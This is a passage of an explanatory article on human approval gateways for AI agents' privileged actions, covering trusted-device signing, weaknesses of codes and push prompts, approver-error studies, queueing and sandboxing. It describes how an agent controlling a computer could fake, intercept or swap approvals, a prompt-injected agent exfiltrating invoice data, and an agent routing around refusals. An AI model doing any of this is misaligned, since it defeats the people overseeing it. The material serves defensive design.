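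They prove that no protocol can do this if the computer is the only connection between the person and the service. The agent can keep the request from the real approver and run an imitation that always accepts. The service then receives exactly the messages a willing approver would have sent, so it cannot detect the difference. A password would not help for long, because the agent could read it the first time the approver typed it.

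The approval therefore has to end at a trusted device that the agent can neither read nor operate. This rule is slightly stricter than the theorem, which requires only one protection on each side of the device. On the approver's side, the device must either show something the agent cannot read or accept input the agent cannot forge. On the service's side, the device must either receive a secret the agent cannot read or send a message the agent cannot forge. The stricter rule is easier to apply and keeps confidential previews away from the agent.

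If the approver can only press "yes" on a trusted button, the device also has to reliably show the exact request. Otherwise, the agent can attach that "yes" to a different request. The service also needs evidence that the key belongs to a genuine device, because the agent could otherwise enrol a key of its own.

Breckenridge and colleagues also define a strong version that holds even when the person tries to delegate approval to the agent. An approver with a long queue has a motive to do this. A card reader for online banking illustrates the difference. The customer types the payment details into the reader, which displays a code that depends on them. This protects an honest customer well, but a careless one could leave the card in a reader connected to the computer and give the agent the PIN.

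The Countersign prototype meets the strong definition with an ordinary Android phone. During enrolment, the phone creates a signing key in secure hardware that cannot export it. The phone then sends the service the public key and a certificate chain that ends at Google's root certificate. The service checks that the key is in secure hardware, that using it requires the user to authenticate, and that the correct app created it.

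When a request arrives, Countersign displays the text, and the approver presents a fingerprint or other biometric. The sensor sends its reading directly to the secure hardware, so other software cannot fake the reading. The hardware signs the exact text on the screen, and the service verifies the signature. The app stops other apps from drawing over the approval screen. For every approval, the service also has Google check the phone and the app again.

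The secure hardware cannot verify what the screen displayed, so the Android version still depends on an intact operating system. The iPhone version must also assume that nobody has removed the phone's built-in restrictions, because Apple gives the service only limited evidence of this. A third version runs on Ledger hardware wallets, small devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, which have their own screens and do not depend on a phone. The researchers ran all three versions on real devices but did not test how well people used them.

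Countersign has no key recovery, since a backup could give the agent a copy of the key. Someone who loses a phone has to enrol a new one. The operator should treat that enrolment as a privileged operation and verify the person's identity without relying on a computer that an agent can use. Otherwise an attacker could bypass the phone's protection by claiming to have lost it.

An operator may not need special equipment for every approver. If no agent runs on Okafor's laptop or can reach it, the laptop can serve as the trusted device. It can no longer do so once somebody installs a coding agent or browser agent on it.

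### Codes, prompts and passkeys compared

The table compares the common channels when an agent may control the approver's computer.

| Channel | Where the approver sees the action | How an agent could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Code by email or text message | Usually on the computer | Read the code and enter it |
| Push prompt with one tap | On the phone, if the app supports it | Send prompts until the approver taps, or tap if it controls the phone |
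| Push prompt with number matching | On the computer, and on the phone if the app supports it | Show the number for its own request beside a harmless one |
| Hardware-backed passkey without a screen | On the computer | Substitute another request before the approver touches the key |
| Countersign, or a hardware key with a screen | On the trusted device | Submit a misleading request and hope that the approver accepts it |

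Emailed codes are the weakest choice because many agents have access to email. An authenticator app that generates six-digit codes keeps the codes out of the inbox, but it doesn't show the action being approved, and the approver still types the code into the computer. An agent that sees the setup code on the screen can generate every later code.

Breckenridge and colleagues find that even a well-configured push prompt, with a biometric check and no fallback to text messages, does not meet their definition because the service gets no proof that the enrolled phone is genuine. A company that already trusts the provider to check this may reasonably accept the remaining risk, but it should still turn off the fallbacks, since an attacker will choose the weakest method available.

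With number matching, the computer shows a number and the approver enters it in the phone app. This protects against an attacker who sends prompts at random, because the approver has no number to enter. It works much like CIBA's binding message and has the same weakness if the agent controls the computer's screen.

A hardware-backed passkey gives the strongest proof of identity of the widely available methods. Its private key cannot leave the device, whereas many other passkeys sync through a cloud account. But a small security key with only a button cannot show its owner what it is signing, so it too fails the definition. It still works well on a computer with no agent. An approver who needs an agent on their main computer is safer using a separate phone or a security key with a screen.

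### What products support in late 2026

The Model Context Protocol's authorization rules of 28 July 2026 do not include RFC 9470 among the standards they build on. As WorkOS notes, a server therefore has no standard way to ask a client for a more recent login. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the same revision explains how clients can request refresh tokens, which renew access without a new login. Refresh tokens make long jobs easier to run, but they can also lengthen the time between a login and the action it supports.

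The protocol lets a server pause a tool call and send the user to a web page outside the agent's software. A server could use this feature, called URL-mode elicitation, to collect an approval. The server must check who opens the link, because an attacker could start a request and trick somebody else into completing it. This check does not cover how recently that person logged in, so the web page itself must require a fresh login.

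Clients differ in whether they accept web links, forms or both. Under the protocol, each client declares which it accepts, and an empty declaration means forms only. A server must not send a link to a client that has not declared support for links. Vercel, a web-hosting company, says that in practice the choice between links and forms depends on what released clients support.

Some clients have had trouble even with the simpler task of adding a permission. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported in February 2026 that the only way to grant a missing permission was to log out completely and consent again. A developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *Mixed Auth & Scope Escalation Dissonance with MCP Spec*, describes a mismatch between the protocol and OpenAI's instructions for building apps. These are individual reports, and later versions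 may have fixed the problems.

An approval gateway can avoid most of these limitations because the agent needs only a draft identifier and, later, a result. The approver's login can take place entirely between the gateway, the login service and the approver's device, so it doesn't depend on what the agent's software supports.

Ping Identity's *Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication* and Curity's *Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) Flow* already document working support for CIBA. Connect2id does too, and its server typically opens an app on the user's phone. Before choosing a product, an operator should check whether its app can display the full action being approved or only a short code.

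Push products also differ in which actions their prompts can cover. According to Breckenridge and colleagues, Duo lets any service send a prompt for an arbitrary action, while Microsoft Authenticator and Okta Verify cover only logins to their own companies' platforms. A login prompt from either of those two could confirm that Okafor is present, but the gateway would have to show the deletion elsewhere.

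Support for describing the action being approved is still developing. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a standard error for requests whose authorization details are insufficient, with instructions for correcting them. This error would serve roughly the same purpose for RFC 9396 as the RFC 9470 challenge serves for logins. The proposal was an early draft in June 2026, so products are unlikely to support it yet.

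Devices that meet the strong definition are rarer. One is the Wultra Talisman, a security key with a screen and keypad that banks and other companies issue to their customers. It displays the action and signs only after the user enters a PIN on the keypad. Ledger's wallets qualify only with a purpose-built app, such as the one from Countersign, an open-source prototype. Android once had a feature that displayed and signed a confirmation in secure hardware, but Google deprecated it because few developers used it and it was costly to maintain.

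For most operators, the practical choice in late 2026 is therefore a hardware-backed passkey on a device that runs no agent, combined with a gateway that checks the login time and the exact request. The few actions that could ruin the company may justify a device with its own trusted screen.

### Proof of identity is not proof of understanding

Even the strongest of these methods shows only that a particular person accepted a particular text. Suppose the preview for vol-17 shows "attached services: unknown", and Okafor overlooks it and touches the fingerprint sensor. The signature is valid and the record is accurate, but the gateway deletes a volume that customers may need. Breckenridge and colleagues explicitly do not address whether people read requests or approve them without reading.

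A fingerprint check may make an approver pause, but with approval fatigue the check can become a habit too. A login record cannot show how many harmful requests Okafor misses.

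## How often human approvers stop a harmful request

In two experiments from 2026, people supervising a simulated agent accepted between about a quarter and two-thirds of the requests they should have refused, depending on how the software presented the decision. The miss probability is the chance that an approver accepts a harmful request, and the target set earlier allows one miss in 730, or about 0.14 per cent. Nothing real was at stake in either experiment and bad requests were common, so neither closely resembles a gateway approver's job. But they give some idea of which mistakes people make and which designs reduce them.

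### Judging each action or setting rules in advance

Yan compared three ways of giving an agent permission. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant sorted email, arranged a trip to the airport and tidied up afterwards. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for its tasks. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for (overreach), such as buying a 25-dollar lounge pass and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

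One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a language model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group, the 35 people who set the standing rules described earlier, received a prompt only where a rule was set to "ask".

| Design | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18 | 142 of 238 (60%) | 96 of 238 (40%) |
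| A model reviews first | 44 | 10 | 166 of 308 (54%) | 142 of 308 (46%) |
| Own standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 97 of 245 (40%) | 133 of 199 (67%) |

After statistical adjustment, requiring a person to judge every action blocked 20.1 percentage points more overreach than standing rules did (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Review by a model blocked 14.5 points more than the rules, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. People who judged every action let 94 per cent of the necessary actions through, so their better result did not come from refusing everything.

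The rules did worse partly because most of them were set to "ask", which sent 199 of the 245 overreach actions back to the participants, who approved 133 of them. The "never" rules blocked another 31, and the "allow" rules let the remaining 15 through. Every private-data action in the simulation was overreach, so a "never" rule there would have blocked no legitimate actions, yet only ten of the 35 participants chose one.

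It is less clear why this group approved two-thirds of the overreach it was asked about, when people who judged every action approved 40 per cent. The most cautious participants had chosen "never" and so received fewer prompts, which would raise the approval rate. That cannot fully explain the gap, because 60 per cent of the group's overreach went ahead even when automatic blocks are counted as refusals. People who have set rules may feel that they have already been careful, but the study did not test this. Participants also approved 24 of 56 overreach actions of a kind they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

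In the group with a model, the model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, so every failure was a human error. Participants answered only ten prompts and still approved nearly half of the overreach actions. Fewer prompts did not improve their judgement, although participants had little time to tire in a session of about 11 minutes.

Not every action that overreaches is harmful. Thirty of the 34 people who judged every action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which few of them would regret. Excluding that call lowers their approval rate from 40 to 32 per cent. Twelve of the 34 approved the permanent deletion of the timesheet, the action most like a privileged request. Someone responsible for a real database would probably be more careful than a participant with nothing to lose.

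Yan recruited some of the standing-rules group later, without random assignment, but the results were similar among the participants who were originally randomised. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so an operator cannot rely on approvers' own reports to judge whether a gate works.

### When permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

Yan's participants could judge each action from its description, which is not always possible. Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent follows instructions injected into a vendor's note and copies raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks to send that file to the auditor. The agent is allowed to use the email tool, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary. Sending the file is forbidden only because of where its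 contents came from, which the approval request does not show.

The example comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), which tested four approval screens on such requests and on simpler ones. The study recruited 80 volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six on harmful requests and six on harmless ones, for a total of 960.

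| Screen | Harmful requests approved, of 120 | Harmless requests approved, of 120 | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 66 (55%) | 110 (92%) | 16.3 seconds |
| Description and exact arguments | 52 (43%) | 108 (90%) | 23.4 seconds |
| Arguments, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 39 (33%) | 105 (88%) | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 29 (24%) | 103 (86%) | 33.2 seconds |

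The last screen quoted the user's restriction and listed the exact transfer awaiting approval. Directly above the buttons, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Reviewers could open the recorded events behind that statement. The screen did not label the request a violation, so reviewers had to compare the consequence with the restriction themselves.

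Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Reorganising the same facts prevented another ten errors, but this benefit is uncertain. The adjusted difference between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful approvals, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Reviewers also refused more legitimate work with the fuller screens, rejecting 17 of 120 harmless requests with the last screen, compared with 10 with the short description.

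Even with the best screen, reviewers approved 7 of the 40 harmful requests that they could have recognised from the request alone, and 22 of the 80 that depended on earlier events. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each of the last two screens. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to describe data that has passed through several files, and that a diagram or a step-by-step account might work better.

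A statement of consequences also depends on an accurate record of what the agent did. Their monitor builds this record from the agent's actual tool calls and ignores the agent's own account. When the agent reads files z₁ to zₖ and writes a new file z′, the monitor applies the rule:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

Here L is a file's lineage, meaning everything it may derive from. The new file inherits the lineage of every input, even if the agent copied nothing sensitive from some of them. This can cause needless warnings, but it preserves the link from report.csv back to the raw invoices through any number of intermediate copies.

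In a separate test without human reviewers, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported incomplete evidence for the other six. When the researchers set it to block everything it flagged or could not resolve, one agent did something harmful in 6 of 120 attacked runs, down from 52, and another in 7, down from 58. No screen reduced harmful approvals nearly as much, which supports using deny rules wherever a program can recognise a violation.

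The monitor caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier events, but only 51 when part of the event record was missing. An approval gateway would often lack part of the record too, because it receives privileged calls but not the ordinary reads and writes an agent may use to build a file like report.csv. To show the approver where the file came from, the operator would also have to send the gateway a record of those operations.

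### Whether reviewers become less careful

Neither experiment took much more than 20 minutes, so neither could show how months of approving requests affect a person. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews made over about seven months by 400 people who repeatedly checked code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The reviewers approved 30.1 per cent of submissions in the earlier part of their records and 36.8 per cent in the later part. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 per cent, from 1.01 to 0.79, between the first and last tenths of their reviews.

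Yu and colleagues consider habituation, which is much the same as approval fatigue, the most likely cause. The rival explanation is that the agents' code improved, since the agents received updates during 2025. If so, reviewers would be right to approve it more often.

The submissions did not get smaller, so a lighter reading load does not explain the rise in approvals. Approval of agents' code rose while approval of human-written code fell in the same projects, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient. But approval rates would also diverge this way if the agents had improved. That could also explain why reviewers left fewer comments, since better code needs fewer corrections.

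The best evidence for habituation is that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did. An update to an agent reaches new and experienced reviewers on the same day, so if better code were the whole explanation, the date should have mattered more. However, reviewers gain experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate. Experienced reviewers may also have learned which tasks an agent does well and given it more of those.

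The median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. This includes time spent waiting for review, so it does not show whether reviewers read more or less carefully.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality, so their data show that approval became more common but not that reviewers missed more faults. To test that, researchers would have to know which submissions were faulty, for example by planting some themselves. This matters because people who warn about excessive prompting often assume that reviewers become fatigued. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models how a guard that requests approval more often could let more harmful actions through, but the result comes from simulated reviewers.

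### How developers treat permission prompts

Developers seem to approve an agent's permission prompts much more readily than its code. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Claude Code users approve 93 per cent of its prompts. Most of these prompts are presumably harmless and users should approve them, so the figure does not measure how often users approve harmful ones.

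Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skimmed them, 20.6 per cent said they approved by default, and 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time. Respondents could choose more than one answer. The researchers think the 33.6 per cent figure is probably too low, because people tend to overstate their own diligence. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another described reading nothing when a deadline was three hours away.

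The same survey gives some support for sending approvers only privileged requests. About 77 per cent of respondents said they check requests more carefully when these involve writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 64 per cent said the same of unexpected requests. Privileged requests may get more attention because they stand out among routine ones, and an approver who saw only deletions and payments would lose that contrast.

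Some users respond to fatigue by removing the prompts. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing file access. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described possible attacks or weaknesses. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 of those, actions ran under automatic approval, so nobody judged the individual request. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt gave the user too little information.

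An operator can prevent the larger problem by not letting approvers change the gateway's settings, although an approver can still click "approve" on everything. The uninformative prompts need a different remedy. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains, and even a careful reader cannot tell from the command what that code will do to the files.

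Zhong and colleagues therefore argue for showing people effects instead of commands. Their prototype, YoloFS, lets the agent run a command but stores its file changes separately. The user sees which files the command changed and chooses whether to keep the changes. This avoids the guesswork of a preview, but it works only for effects the system can hold back, so YoloFS still prompts the user before the agent reads a sensitive file.

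The reports cannot show how often prompts work. A refused request does no damage, so nobody posts a complaint about it.

### When one request in 10,000 is harmful

The approver in the running example sees a harmful request only about once every 50 days. By contrast, 39 per cent of the actions in Yan's simulation were overreach, and half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were harmful. Results from psychology suggest that people would be worse at stopping harmful requests when such requests are rare.

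The classic experiments use visual search, in which people look for a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase X-ray. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues first showed that people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did.

Professionals make the same error. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 specialist radiologists over nine months. Cancer remained rare, at about 1 per cent of cases, and the radiologists missed 30 per cent of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 images in a laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed only 12 per cent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been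 missed in the clinic, so radiologists could see those seven when cancer was common.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is weakened because the clinic differed from the laboratory in more than the number of cancers. They point out that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed they were examining real patients. The 30 per cent figure is also imprecise because it is based on only 50 cancers, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 19 to 44 per cent.

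Psychologists distinguish two causes of such misses. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a person can tell targets from everything else. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the person requires before reporting a target. If H is the share of targets that someone reports and F is the share of other items that they wrongly report, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The radiologists' false alarm rate was 27 per cent in the laboratory and 20 per cent in the clinic. Their criterion rose from −0.28 in the laboratory to 0.16 in the clinic, which means they needed more evidence before reporting a cancer. Their sensitivity fell from 1.79 to 1.37, perhaps because of other differences between the two settings.

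Across many studies, a shift in the criterion accounts for most of the effect. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in the criterion towards answering "absent", but no reliable change in sensitivity. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The average shift may be overestimated, because smaller studies reported larger shifts and the researchers could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

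If approvers behave in the same way, Okafor might notice that a deletion looks odd and accept it anyway, because odd deletions have always turned out to be fine. Making it easy to refuse a doubtful request would then help more than teaching Okafor to recognise more warning signs, but Okafor would also refuse more legitimate requests.

Other remedies have mostly failed in the laboratory. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce the effect in several ways, including pairing searchers and forcing slower responses. The only method that worked was showing searchers short bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer, but it also increased false alarms.

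The effect may carry over only partly from visual search to approving requests. A closer task is checking identity documents, in which people decide whether a face matches a photograph. *You shall not pass* reports experiments in which participants made more errors on whichever answer was rarer, even when it made up 20 per cent of cases. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift is larger when people learn after every decision whether they were right. In some classification tasks without feedback, the reverse happens, and people start to count borderline cases as examples of the rare category. Approvers usually fall somewhere between these two conditions, because they learn only that nothing has gone wrong so far.

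Harmful requests at the gateway are also much rarer than the targets in these studies. In most of the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, targets appeared in 2 to 5 per cent of cases, and few studies went below 1 per cent. At one in 10,000, harmful requests are 100 times rarer than cancers were in the radiologists' clinic.

None of this evidence gives a miss rate for a trained approver who is accountable for rare and severe requests. Training and accountability should make such an approver better than Yan's participants, but rarity should make them worse. The radiologists were trained and accountable, and they still missed 30 per cent. But a shadow on a mammogram may be more ambiguous than the statement "this volume serves 400 customers". An approver who missed 30 per cent of harmful requests would accept about two of the seven that arrive each year, which is too few for anyone to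 notice a pattern.

Training may also wear off. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that people who oversee AI agents instead of doing the work themselves gradually lose the knowledge they need to recognise mistakes in it. A database engineer who only approves an agent's deletions may forget which volumes matter. Much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation and from people who use AI for writing or analysis, so it does not show how quickly an approver would lose this knowledge.

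### What the approval screen should show

These findings favour a screen that describes consequences and sets them beside the user's original instructions. For the deletion of vol-17, it might look like this:

```text
DELETE STORAGE VOLUME vol-17 (staging)

Instructions to agent:  "Free up space. Keep all release-test data."
If you approve:         vol-17 and its 2 backups will be deleted
Can this be undone?     No. The gateway found no other copy
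Relevant history:       Release test wrote 40 GB to vol-17    [open]
Attached services:      0                                     [open]
Not known:              Whether anyone still needs the data

Agent's reason:         "Unused since the last release test"

[Refuse]   [Refuse and block deletions in this task]   [Approve]
```

The approver should refuse this request because the volume holds release-test data, which the user told the agent to keep. A prompt that named only the volume and the operation would not have shown this conflict. The agent's reason, although true, makes the deletion sound sensible.

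Hossain and colleagues found that harmful approvals fell as they added the exact action, the user's own words and the relevant history to what approvers saw, which supports showing all three. They also recommend showing gaps in the evidence, so "Not known" has its own line, where the approver is less likely to overlook it.

The sample screen shows whether anyone can undo the deletion because Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners weigh recoverability when they decide, and propose that prompts state what recovery is possible. They also found that people may not know what a refusal covers. After one interviewee had refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. The sample screen therefore separates refusing one deletion from blocking all deletions in the task. The broader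 refusal works only if the gateway enforces it on later requests. No experiment has yet shown that either feature reduces harmful approvals.

In Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers took about twice as long to judge the two fullest screens as to judge the short description, and they rated those screens as much more demanding. Details that seldom affect the decision can go behind the "open" links. Salerno and colleagues found that 42 per cent of practitioners sometimes cut short or skip an agent's displayed reasoning because of time, fatigue or the amount of text, so adding all of it to the screen would probably do little good.

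Bengio and colleagues report that Google DeepMind expects some attackers to target human approvers by tiring them out or showing them harmless-looking summaries. The sample screen therefore takes its description from the gateway's own records and puts the agent's reason last.

A clear summary can also mislead approvers when it is wrong. If the gateway failed to find a service that used vol-17, the screen would show "0", just as it would if no service used it. Links to the evidence help only if approvers open them. Hossain and colleagues did not test whether reviewers notice a false or incomplete summary, and they call for a study that does.

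## Delay, staffing and the number of requests a person can judge

A careful review takes time, and each request from the agent waits until a reviewer is free. Suppose Okafor spends an average of two minutes on each request and the agent makes its 200 privileged requests within an eight-hour day. The reviews fill 400 of the 480 minutes, or 83 per cent of the day. Although Okafor is idle for the other 80 minutes, the average request waits about ten minutes before Okafor opens it, because requests sometimes arrive close together and Okafor cannot use idle time to review requests that have not arrived yet.

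### How to calculate the wait

For one approver, the simplest queueing model gives the average wait as:

W = ρ ÷ (μ − λ), where ρ = λ ÷ μ

Here λ is the number of requests that arrive per hour, μ is the number the approver can judge per hour, and ρ is the share of time the approver is busy. In the example, 25 requests arrive each hour and Okafor can judge 30:

W = (25 ÷ 30) ÷ (30 − 25) = 1/6 hour, or 10 minutes

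When c approvers share one queue, the Erlang C formula applies:

W = C ÷ (cμ − λ)

C is the chance that every approver is busy when a request arrives. For two approvers it equals 2r² ÷ (1 + r), where r is the share of time each is busy. With a second approver, r falls to 42 per cent and C is about 0.245, so the average wait drops to 25 seconds.

Both formulas assume that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate and that review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If every review took exactly two minutes, Okafor's queue would be half as long and the wait would be five minutes. Some requests also wait much longer than the average. With one approver, about 7 per cent wait more than half an hour, and about one a day waits more than an hour, by which time the draft in the earlier design has expired and the gateway has refused it.

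The model also depends on new requests arriving while earlier ones wait. An agent that stops at each request never has two in the queue. If it made 200 requests a day, it would spend 400 minutes of its day waiting for reviews and have only 24 seconds to work between requests. An agent that makes 200 requests a day must therefore be running several tasks at once or doing other work while it waits.

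Finally, the formulas leave out the time an approver spends away from reviews. If Okafor spends 90 minutes of the day on lunch, breaks and a meeting, 390 minutes remain for 400 minutes of reviews, and the queue never clears.

### Nights, bursts and parallel agents

The table shows what happens when an operator adds agents like the first one, with the review time still at two minutes.

| Agents | Requests per hour | Approvers | Time each is busy | Average wait |
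|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1 | 83% | 10 minutes |
| 1 | 25 | 2 | 42% | 25 seconds |
| 2 | 50 | 1 | All of it | Grows all day |
| 2 | 50 | 2 | 83% | 4.5 minutes |
| 2 | 50 | 3 | 56% | 27 seconds |
| 5 | 125 | 5 | 83% | 1.5 minutes |

A larger team shortens waits even when each approver is just as busy, because someone is more likely to be free. This works only if any approver can judge any request. If each of the five approvers knows only one system, the operator has five separate queues with a ten-minute wait in each.

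Bursts cause longer delays than one would expect from the averages. If requests arrive at twice the usual rate for one hour, Okafor falls 20 requests behind and needs another four hours to catch up. If a clean-up job submits 20 deletion requests at once, the last one waits 38 minutes, even if the queue was empty beforehand.

Suppose instead that the agent spreads its 200 requests evenly over 24 hours and Okafor still works eight hours. About 133 requests arrive while Okafor is away. With a one-hour limit on drafts, the gateway refuses about 125 of them before the shift starts. Without a limit, they wait about ten hours on average, and Okafor spends the first six hours of the shift clearing the backlog.

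Keeping one approver on duty around the clock would cut the average wait to 46 seconds, but covering all 168 hours of the week takes about five people. An engineer on call at home would not work as a substitute, because the agent would wake them 67 times in an eight-hour night. It is usually cheaper to have the agent save its privileged work for office hours and ask at night only about emergencies.

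### Review time, breaks and rotation

Small changes in review time have large effects on a busy queue. If Okafor takes 18 seconds longer over each request, the average wait rises from 10 to 53 minutes. If Okafor halves the review time to one minute, the average wait falls to 43 seconds. An approver with a growing queue can clear it in an afternoon by reading less of each request, and nobody will notice the weaker review until a harmful request gets through. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the screen that halved harmful approvals also doubled the time per decision.

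Managers who measure approvers by queue length discourage scrutiny. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that have this effect. They also propose enforced breaks, shifts that divide long-running work among several people, and rotation between tasks or between doing the same task with and without AI.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers, who blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. At 25 requests an hour, Okafor reaches 50 in two hours, which is a reasonable first limit for a turn. The testers were handling a coding agent's routine prompts, so an approver who spends two minutes on each privileged request may tire at a different rate.

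If two approvers take turns, the average wait stays at ten minutes because only one of them handles the queue at a time. With three approvers in rotation, two could always handle the queue while the third does ordinary database work, which would also help them remember which volumes matter.

### Sandboxes and the 84 per cent figure

Reducing the number of requests cuts waiting time without hurrying the approver. A sandbox confines the agent's commands to certain files and network addresses, so the agent can run them without asking. The operating system enforces these limits, including on any script that a command starts, and a proxy outside the sandbox controls which servers the agent can reach. The user gets a prompt only when the agent tries to go beyond these limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84 per cent in internal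 use.

The same reduction would leave 32 of the 200 daily requests, or four an hour. Okafor would be busy 13 per cent of the time:

W = (4 ÷ 30) ÷ (30 − 4) ≈ 0.0051 hours, or about 18 seconds

A sandbox alone probably can't cut an approval gateway's requests by this much. Anthropic removed prompts for commands whose effects stay inside the sandbox, and a gateway with a well-chosen list of privileged endpoints would never have sent those commands to an approver. An agent has to act outside the sandbox to delete a volume at an outside host or pay an invoice. The operator can still move some privileged work inside, for example by giving the agent a disposable copy of a database to test a migration on.

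Sandboxes are also high-maintenance, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, because somebody has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. They can also fail. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs after failures at trust boundaries and along outgoing routes that the sandbox permitted.

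### Standing permissions, whole plans and batches

A standing permission lets the gateway forward a kind of request without asking for approval again. People tend to make these permissions far too broad. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It counted 5 per cent who allowed any command and another 43 per cent whose rules were nearly as broad, such as one allowing everything that runs through Python.

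Permissions also tend to accumulate. Wang and colleagues found only two systems, Cursor's administrator policy and OpenClaw, that had any way to narrow an agent's permissions again. Salerno and colleagues warn against turning repeated approvals into a rule, because the person may have approved out of fatigue. The person who maintains a gateway's policy should write each permission, limit the arguments it allows and give it an expiry date.

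Standing rules may save little time at first. Yan's participants averaged 129 seconds on permissions with standing rules, including the time to write them, and 142 seconds when they judged every action. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the saving would grow over a longer day because people write the rules only once.

Reviewers who approve a whole plan make one decision instead of many. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see but 3 per cent of individual permission requests. People evidently engage more with plans, but the higher rejection rate does not show that they notice danger, because they may reject a plan for being clumsy or missing the point.

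A plan is also only a description of what the agent intends. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. If the plan lists the exact calls, the gateway can make it binding by approving those calls and refusing any others. This suits a migration with 12 known steps, but not an investigation in which each step depends on the last, so the operator has to add checkpoints to the investigation. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirmation during a task to a single confirmation at the end, though a preference is weak evidence of how many errors people catch.

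Batching shows the approver related requests together. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish a logical unit of work before showing all the changes at once. In a list of 20 volumes to delete, the approver may notice the one that belongs to production more easily than if it had its own screen. The approver may also miss it among the other 19 if the screen offers an "approve all" button, so the approver should be able to refuse single items.

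Batching adds its own delay. At 25 requests an hour, a batch of ten takes about 22 minutes to fill, and the average request in it waits 11 minutes before the approver sees it. Batches therefore work best for requests the agent can prepare together, such as the 20 deletions of a clean-up job.

### Screening by risk and by a second model

Risk-based screening sends only the more dangerous requests to a person. Wang and colleagues cite RTBAS, a research system that stopped every targeted attack in controlled experiments and reduced the agent's usefulness by only 2 per cent. They found no commercial product using it in April 2026.

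One system reportedly predicts users' approval decisions with 85.1 per cent accuracy. In Claude Code, a program that always predicted "approve" would be right 97 per cent of the time, because users approve that share of prompts. A program trained to copy people's decisions may also learn their mistakes.

Review by a second language model has moved fastest from research into products. In Claude Code's auto mode, fixed rules allow harmless actions such as reading files, and edits inside the project folder also skip review. A language-model classifier judges the rest. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. Only the requests it flags go to a second stage, which reasons before deciding.

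Anthropic hides the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls from the classifier, so that neither the agent's arguments nor injected instructions can lead it to approve an action it should block. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the software asks the user to decide.

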